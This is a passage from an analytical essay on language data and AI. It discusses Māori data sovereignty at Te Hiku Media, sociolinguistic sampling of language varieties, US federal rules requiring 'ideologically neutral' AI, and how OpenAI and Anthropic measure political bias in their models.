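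Users have to sign a binding agreement to respect these limits. Within them, they can use the tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. They remain guardians of the data they submit and can decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Under the terms for Te Hiku's pronunciation app, however, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of what users record and may train its own models on it.

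African legal researchers wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License with African language data in mind. It gives people in developing countries easier terms than users in richer countries, who may have to offer something in return. The licence addresses the same imbalance of resources but leaves the data more open than Te Hiku does.

A licence binds only the people who accept it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, as Kukutai points out. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), this included 1,381 hours of Māori. That was 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first model.

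Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded with the article *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked who had given OpenAI the data and the right to release a model derived from it. In *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori. Retraining would be expensive and wouldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

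Te Hiku has kept its position. Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), which describes a December 2025 interview with Te Hiku's chief executive, presents its work as proof that technology can "empower, not erase, indigenous knowledge if we control it". Te Hiku is also extending its approach to other languages through Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project that aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools and keep their data (Indigenous Business Review, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Hill's *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig also argued in November 2026 that data should stay in Māori hands.

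### Grieve's case for representing every variety

Jack Grieve and nine other linguists at the University of Birmingham focus instead on sampling. They want developers to decide which language a model should represent and then sample it properly. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl et al., 2025) argues that every language model is a model of some variety of a language, even if its developers don't know which.

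They define a variety as a population of texts, including conversations and speeches, marked out by facts about how people produced them. The most important are the speakers' social background (dialect), the situation (register) and the time (period). Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are a variety on this definition, and so is the whole of English. A corpus is a sample from such a population, even if it is a bad one. The linguists write that a handful of British emails and conversations represents British English, "just not very well".

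Grieve and colleagues recommend identifying the variety a model is meant to serve, identifying the smaller varieties within it, and sampling from each. They apply this advice to five problems.

| Problem | Proposal | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Include all the major dialects, so that models understand more people and learn from groups' own words about themselves | Research linking gaps in data to poorer service; no test of whether their sampling method reduces stereotypes |
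| Domain adaptation, or preparing a model for a particular use | Train it further on the variety used there | Two studies in which adapting models to a dialect or register improved hate speech detection |
| Alignment, or making AI behave as society expects | Balance dialects and registers to capture a society's range of values | No direct test |
| Language change | Keep sampling as the language and its varieties change | No direct test |
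| Scale | Put diversity of text ahead of quantity | A comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-J; the decline of models trained on other models' output |

Domain adaptation has the best support. Developers have often improved models by training them further on text from the field where people will use them, and the hate speech studies extend this to dialects. Grieve and colleagues also suggest combining corpora when the right one doesn't exist. For example, a developer without Scottish medical notes could use other Scottish writing and medical notes from elsewhere. The idea is sensible, but they cite no test of it.

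Training on more text in a dialect should improve a model's accuracy on that dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest it may not reduce the model's social bias against the dialect's speakers.

The evidence about scale is weaker than Grieve and colleagues suggest. They call GPT-3's advantage over GPT-J "especially clear" evidence for diversity, but the largest GPT-3 had nearly thirty times as many parameters. Its data also wasn't obviously more diverse, since OpenAI filtered web pages more strictly than the makers of the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. A fair test would train identical models on equal amounts of text and vary only the mix of dialects and registers.

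On alignment, Grieve and colleagues concede that a perfectly balanced corpus would still contain racist writing, because some people write it. They propose giving more weight to groups whose outlook society wants to encourage. Somebody has to choose those groups, and sociolinguists can't do that by measuring how people speak.

They also argue that AI-assisted writing can't be left out of future corpora because it will be part of how people use language. Yet they cite the decline of models trained on other models' output as evidence for the value of diversity. A developer who accepts both points would have to include some machine-written text but limit the amount.

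### A dialect that disappeared and came back

Te Hiku's work comes close to a practical test of Grieve's advice, though it was not an experiment. Many speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions of the model spelled such words correctly, but a new version wrote *haka mua*, roughly "dance front", for *whakamua*, "forward".

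In a ten-word sentence, that mistake counts as one wrong word and one extra word, for an error rate of 20%. The new version's overall error rate had improved, but Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release it because it failed the people they were building it for. They were less concerned that the new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, another new fault, because either word made a grammatical sentence.

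The team suspected that the problem came from the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, because an "h" sound in English is almost always spelled "h". It solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of Māori recordings with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial data that switched between the two languages. The overall error rate fell again.

The case supports Grieve's view that adding data can worsen recognition of a variety if the data comes from somewhere else. But the team made both additions before the fix, so nobody can say how much the regional recordings contributed. It also took people who knew the dialect to notice the fault, because it didn't show in the average error rate.

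Proportional sampling would have produced too little Māori speech. If Te Hiku had divided 5,000 hours of New Zealand speech according to the share of people who speak Māori fluently, 75 hours would have been in Māori, less than a quarter of what volunteers recorded in ten days. Grieve and colleagues say a corpus should reflect how distinctive each dialect is as well as its size. That would justify a larger share for Māori, but they don't say how to combine the two criteria.

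### When the speakers say no

Community control and representative sampling often lead to the same choices. Te Hiku's promise of guardianship encouraged people to contribute, and their recordings later helped restore a regional pronunciation. The two standards conflict when a developer could represent a community better by taking data its members don't want to give.

Suppose a city uses a language model to sort residents' messages. It misreads 6% of messages in standard English and 20% of those in a minority variety. The developer could collect half a million public posts by people who write in that variety, and a trial suggests that training on them would cut that 20% error rate to 12%. A community association objects because its members fear that the developer will sell a model that can imitate them, and they expect nothing in return.

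If residents send 1,000 messages a day in the variety, the choices might look like this.

| What the developer does | Messages misread per day | Who controls the use of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the posts anyway | 120 | The developer |
| Leaves the variety out | 200 | The association |
| Uses posts only from individuals who agree | 180 | Each writer |
| Pays for new writing under an agreed licence | 150 | The developer and the association |

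Someone who cares only about representation would collect the posts, because omitting them makes the corpus a worse sample of the city's English. A supporter of community control would accept the refusal, even though it leaves 80 more messages misread each day.

A compromise based on individual consent may satisfy neither side. The people who agree may not write like those who refuse. Posts from those who agree would also help the model imitate the rest of the community, including people who refused. Kukutai makes a related argument for collective rights, noting that large technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups, which individual data rights do little to prevent.

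Grieve and colleagues have no answer to the association, because a theory of sampling can define a good sample but can't establish whether anyone is entitled to take it. Survey researchers, who face the same limit, want answers from everyone but accept refusals and report the response rate. A developer could likewise leave the posts out, disclose the gap in a data statement, and have a person read the messages the model is likely to get wrong.

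The developer should also try to negotiate before giving up. The association might accept a model that reads the variety but doesn't write in it, much as Te Hiku lets people use its tools but not build Māori corpora with them. This would work only if the developer kept control of the model, since it couldn't enforce the limit on copies that anyone can download and change.

### Is inclusion a benefit at all?

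The example assumes that the speakers would benefit from being in the corpus. Iker Erdocia, Bettina Migge and Britta Schneider question that assumption in *Language is not a data set* (2024). They criticise "dataism", which here means treating text and recordings as if they could represent a language completely. A language is also something people do together, and much of what matters about an utterance depends on who says it, to whom, and with what right. In *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*, Schneider and Migge trace parallels between colonial ideas about language and those now common in AI.

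Many Māori regard genealogies as sacred, and there are rules about who may recite or hear them. A transcript can preserve every name without preserving those rules. Adding it to a public corpus would make a model's Māori data more complete but would break the rules. Te Hiku's specialists therefore keep restricted knowledge for the people entitled to it.

The criticism also applies to Grieve's definition. Researchers sampling from a "population of texts" consider speakers and situations when they choose the sample, but the model usually receives little more than the words. Even a perfectly representative corpus could leave out most of what its speakers think is important.

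Inclusion may still be worthwhile. Te Hiku, whose community had asked for captions and transcribed archives, has turned thousands of hours of speech into data. To do so, its staff had to simplify the language, for example by adopting one spelling system for people who pronounce the same word differently. The community could judge whether the tools it wanted were worth simplifying the language. The case against dataism is strongest when a company makes that judgement for people who will never use the product.

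Leaving a language or dialect out of training data can also do harm. The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* warns that transcripts can affect a person's liberty, diagnosis or welfare payments, and that software may rewrite non-standard speech to fit the language it was trained on. A patient whose doctor uses such software can't avoid being turned into data, so excluding their dialect from the training corpus only makes the record less accurate. MIT Technology Review's article argues that services available only in dominant languages push people to stop using their own, which is one reason Te Hiku built speech tools.

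### Who speaks for the community?

The association in the example might represent 10,000 speakers, of whom 300 attended a vote. If 210 of them voted against the developer, the refusal would have the support of 70% of those present but the explicit support of only 2.1% of all speakers. Speakers who wanted a better service would have to accept the refusal.

Māori disagree about these matters too. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and technology, complains that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society and on licences that conflict with Māori sovereignty, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. In Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025), Taiuru also said that companies already have the language, which suggests that withholding new recordings can have only a limited effect.

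People also disagree about which variety of Māori the technology should speak. Te Hiku is accountable to five tribes and admits that its test favours the far north. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato told Te Ao Māori News that he wants tools for particular dialects instead of "a general, common Māori language" (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI*, 2026). He supervised the creation of an artificial voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. IEEE Spectrum reported that he thinks the three tribes its speaker belongs to should be the voice's guardians instead of the university, and that he has been discussing guardianship with them. Even tribes may be too large a unit for some decisions, since Māori also belong to *hapū*, smaller kinship groups with their own responsibilities.

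These disputes don't make the developer a better judge of what the speakers want. Governments and trade unions also make decisions that bind people who voted the other way, and those people can challenge their leaders. Few speakers have that power over an AI company. But a developer should find out whom an organisation represents and how it reached its decision before treating its answer as that of all speakers.

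Māori have unusually strong institutions for controlling their data. Kukutai credits the tribes' political and economic power and the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their treasures. Many now count data among those treasures. Speakers of AAE or Scottish English have no comparable body that could sign a licence for all of them. For most varieties of English, a developer who wants to respect community control would first have to find a community organisation that speakers accept, and there may not be one.

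## The US demand for ideologically neutral AI

Te Hiku could set terms for language technology because it held recordings that companies wanted, while a government can do so because it is a very large customer. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

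### What vendors have to show

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The first part of the neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second part, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asked for those judgements or can easily find out about them. On its own, that exception would let a company sell a deliberately slanted model as long as it disclosed the slant, but the first part would still count against such a model.

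Vought (2025), in the 11 December memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. His memo lists what agencies must request from every vendor and what else they may request.

| Always | If the agency wants more |
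|---|---|
| The developer's policy on acceptable use | Training steps that affect how accurate the answers are |
| A model, system or data card, summarising training, risks and test scores | System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question |
| Guides for users | What the safety filters block |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
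| | Any training or development outside the US, and in which country |
| | Changes made to comply with another government's rules |
| | Changes made by a reseller |

The memo covers any language model an agency buys, even inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there too. It also exempts free open-source models, but agencies should still check these. Vought accepts that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

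Like the EU and California, OMB doesn't specifically ask whose language a model learned from. Its question about foreign development comes closer than California's law, because the reply could reveal that workers in Nairobi had rated the model's answers. But the agency might be the only one to see that reply, and the question doesn't cover raters inside the United States.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

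### From principles to contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) argued on the legal site Lawfare that the memo let vendors evaluate themselves and did too little about existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies should revise those contracts where practicable, but they can wait until they want to extend one.

The Department of Energy brought the memo to its contracting officers in May through *Acquisition Letter No. AL 2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, was drafting a standard clause for AI purchases. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the clause, including to the unbiased AI principles.

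GSA issued the clause around the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause was due to take effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon then sent guidance supporting both principles to its own buyers, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

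These steps put the principles into purchasing rules and contracts. None of them penalised a vendor for a biased model, so companies can learn little from them about how much or what kind of bias an agency would treat as a breach.

### The order's own wording

The title of the 2025 order uses a partisan word, "woke". Black Americans first used it to mean alert to injustice, and conservatives now use it as an insult. The opening section puts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in quotation marks after the words "so-called", and ranks it among the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. The order presents these judgements as facts, though a Wikipedia editor would have to attribute them to somebody.

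An executive order doesn't have to be as neutral as an encyclopedia article, since voters elect presidents to take sides. But this order defines neutrality for everyone who sells a language model to the government, so its loaded words affect what the rule means.

The order's account of DEI combines four things. Few people defend two of them, distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds. The others are manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Social scientists study unconscious bias and disagree about how well it predicts behaviour. If a federal employee asks a model about that research, the truth-seeking principle requires it to describe the evidence, but a nervous vendor might think the neutrality principle requires it to leave the concept out. The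 sensible reading is that "incorporation" covers building a concept into the model's behaviour but not explaining it, though nothing in the order confirms this.

The neutrality principle gives only one example of a dogma, and it is from the political left. If a Democratic president refused to buy models that favoured "dogmas such as Christian nationalism", most supporters of the current order would probably call the rule partisan, even if they didn't want to use a Christian nationalist chatbot.

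Vought's memo repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". A contract based on the memo can therefore require neutrality without naming a particular dogma. The order is still in force, and an official could still rely on its definition, but the memo shows that the same administration could state the requirement in words its opponents might accept.

The word "intentionally" matters more for the biases that sociolinguists study, because it limits the ban on encoded judgements to what developers do on purpose. OpenAI's engineers presumably didn't mean GPT-3's quality filter to favour newspapers from wealthier areas, and nobody has shown that a developer deliberately taught a model to associate AAE with laziness, so the ban doesn't cover either bias.

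A developer who tried to remove the prejudice against AAE might even worry about breaking the rule. The correction would be deliberate and connected with race, and covert prejudice closely resembles the "unconscious bias" on the order's list. The developer could reasonably reply that the order also condemns racial discrimination, but a cautious company might prefer to avoid the argument.

### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

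On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling government agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

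Until Congress acts, the new term "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. This would include a program that filters spam from an agency's inbox.

AI companies normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. His ban would also cover spam filters if Congress used the order's definition.

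The White House has a point about the old name, "artificial intelligence", which a sociolinguist could hardly call neutral. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that the White House objected in a fact sheet that the word implies mere copying of human thought. John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and people have argued ever since about whether "intelligence" is the right word.

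But the replacement, "super", praises the systems, whereas "artificial" describes how they came to exist, which admirers and critics can both accept. The White House says the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on Truth Social, his social network. "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence", the only other option, which also praises the technology.

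The order has also changed what the old name signals. Before it, a federal official who wrote "AI" revealed nothing about their politics. Trump has since described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying it. In about two months, "AI" has lost some of what Woolard calls anonymity. Giella reports that most officials have complied with the federal order, but not consistently. For example, a State Department page describes one agreement as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times.

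The two orders could conflict. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot on its website to say "Super Intelligence". The term now suggests political loyalty, so a vendor that built it into the chatbot's answers might be encoding a partisan judgement, unless users could easily find the instruction.

### Why a government might ask for neutrality

The demand for neutral software is still reasonable. A pensioner who has to use a government chatbot can't switch to another if they dislike its politics, as they could with a newspaper. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which politically biased models changed users' opinions and decisions, as well as studies that found a liberal bias in most models of the time.

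Governments commonly expect civil servants to keep party politics out of their work without expecting them to have no opinions. The order is also more limited than its title suggests. It says that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market, and it doesn't restrict what companies sell to customers outside the government.

Some of the order's complaints don't depend on conservative politics. The order describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. It doesn't name the company, but the description fits Google's Gemini, which drew complaints about such pictures in early 2024. If a user asks for a realistic picture of the Founding Fathers and gets people who look nothing like them, the picture is wrong, whatever the user thinks of diversity programmes.

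The greater difficulty is that agencies that answer to the president decide whether a model is biased, and people will ask the model about the president. A company with a large federal contract has an incentive to avoid answers that the current administration dislikes, including accurate ones. This pressure is weaker because vendors get a chance to fix a fault before losing the contract and can choose their own bias tests. The self-evaluation that Hickok criticises therefore also gives them some protection from political interference.

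### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

They add that it may be impossible to check whether a system is neutral, since nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and human ratings contain biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give individual answers that are slanted.

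This is a good argument against perfect neutrality, which few buyers expect. A chatbot that declines to recommend a candidate may slightly help the front-runner, but it still interferes less than one that tells people to vote for the front-runner. Fisher and colleagues agree that such differences matter, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality and judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control.

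| Level | Method | What happens | What they think it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (one answer) | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Output | Avoidance | It gives related information without answering directly | Clarity, user's control |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
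| System (all of one model's answers) | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | User's control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's own political leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem (all the models in use) | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Safety, clarity |

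Uniform neutrality does best by these criteria, but a model that gave every user the same conservative answer would satisfy much of what it requires. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that individual answers can still be biased under this method. Reflective neutrality hardly deserves its name, since a system that agrees with every user favours some view in every conversation. It is neutral only in that the developer hasn't chosen that view.

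The federal rules rely heavily on system transparency, because vendors can disclose their system prompts and test results. Fisher and colleagues would go further with a "political nutrition label". The label would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social questions, and the make-up of the teams that developed and evaluated the model, including the human raters.

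The same rules could work against neutrality through diversity, because citizens will have fewer different models to compare if every company that wants federal contracts adjusts its models to the government's idea of neutrality. To limit this, the order directs OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks whether voters should have to show photo identification. The invented answers below illustrate how three of the methods differ.

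| Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Many US states ask voters for identification, and the documents they accept vary. |
| Reasonable pluralism | Supporters say the rule deters fraud and increases trust in elections. Opponents say that this kind of fraud is very rare and that some eligible voters have no photo ID. |
| Output transparency | Yes. It is a small burden that increases trust in elections. This answer is closer to the usual Republican position, and many Democrats would disagree. |

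The first answer contains no recommendation, but "many US states" may make the practice sound normal and therefore acceptable. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that stating education's current share of the budget can look like endorsing it.

The second answer treats a factual question as a matter of opinion. If research shows that people very rarely impersonate other voters, a truthful model should state that as fact. Wikipedia's rule against presenting facts as opinions would require the same. Some readers will then think the answer favors the opponents. The order's two principles seem to conflict here, but only if neutrality means giving each side equal support. A better standard would be to report evidence equally readily whichever side it helps, including any evidence that ID rules have little effect on turnout.

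The third answer openly takes a side. The order's exception seems to permit this, since the user can see the judgement and its political direction. But Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people who knew about the bias. Disclosure, the form of compliance that the order explicitly offers vendors, may therefore do little to protect users from persuasion, and protecting them is the best reason for having the rule.

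None of the three answers contains the terms "voter suppression" or "election integrity", which would suggest a side before any argument was made. Choosing words this carefully is a separate task, whichever method a developer chooses.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which methods models used in practice. They turned 150 political questions into 3,000 prompts by varying the format. GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing it in 8.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and humans checked only 15 answers from each set, with 75% agreement. The models tested are also long out of date.

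Their test shows how hard it is to keep political judgements out of a measure of neutrality. The researchers wrote 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that models should respond to them with a direct opinion rather than several viewpoints. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. Judging Claude too cautious assumes that human rights aren't a matter of political opinion. That assumption is defensible, but governments that reject some of those rights would call it political.

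### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI described its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political emotion
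- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. The GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most people ask ChatGPT about subjects other than politics. Judging how it handles a topic like abortion requires the rate for political questions alone.

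Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making matching requests from opposite sides. For example, one prompt might ask why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republican approach is. A version of Claude compared the two answers and judged whether the model being tested helped both sides with equal care and depth. The evaluation also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

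Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The top four scores are too close to rank those models. The models compared differently on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were only one point apart.

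Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading Claude's answers and could have favoured them. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements, and published the test so that others could run it. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but two graders trained on similar text could still overlook the same things.

Both companies have since released several generations of newer models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The designs are still relevant because Vought's memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of the bias tests agencies can ask vendors about.

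### Can these tests detect loaded wording?

Paired prompts are good for finding unequal treatment of two sides the tester has already identified. If a model writes a passionate essay for one party and a reluctant one for the other, comparing them will probably reveal the difference, but it is less likely to reveal a judgement that appears in both essays.

Suppose a model writes one essay in favour of more immigration and one against it, and both refer to "undocumented immigrants". The essays could be equally long, well argued and persuasive, and so earn a perfect score. Many people who want less immigration would still object that the essay on their side used their opponents' term. If both essays had said "illegal aliens", they could have scored just as high, and people on the other side would have objected.

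OpenAI's test is more sensitive to wording because it also grades each answer by itself. The first fault it penalises includes putting a user's phrase in scare quotes to suggest that their view isn't valid. A chatbot that answered a supporter of diversity programmes in the language of Trump's 2025 order would probably lose points for "so-called". But the test only measures signs of political hostility or favour, and wording can influence readers without showing either.

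"Officer-involved shooting" is the best example, because it made readers more lenient towards the officer but isn't clearly associated with either party. A model could use the phrase both in an essay for more police funding and in one for less, and a paired test would not detect a problem.

Testing this kind of judgement would need different evidence. Researchers could repeat the experiment on police killings with other disputed wordings. They could also show the same answer to people on both sides of a dispute and ask them to mark the terms they wouldn't accept. Both methods cost more than asking a model to grade thousands of essays, and someone still has to suspect a phrase before testing it.

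Political tests also tend to vary the user's opinion but not how the user speaks. A model could give liberals and conservatives equally good answers about taxes and give a worse answer to anyone who asked in AAE. Testers could check for this by translating each pair of prompts into another variety and having native speakers confirm that the meaning hadn't changed. The truth-seeking principle might even justify an agency's request for the results, since it requires accurate answers and makes no exception for how users phrase their questions.
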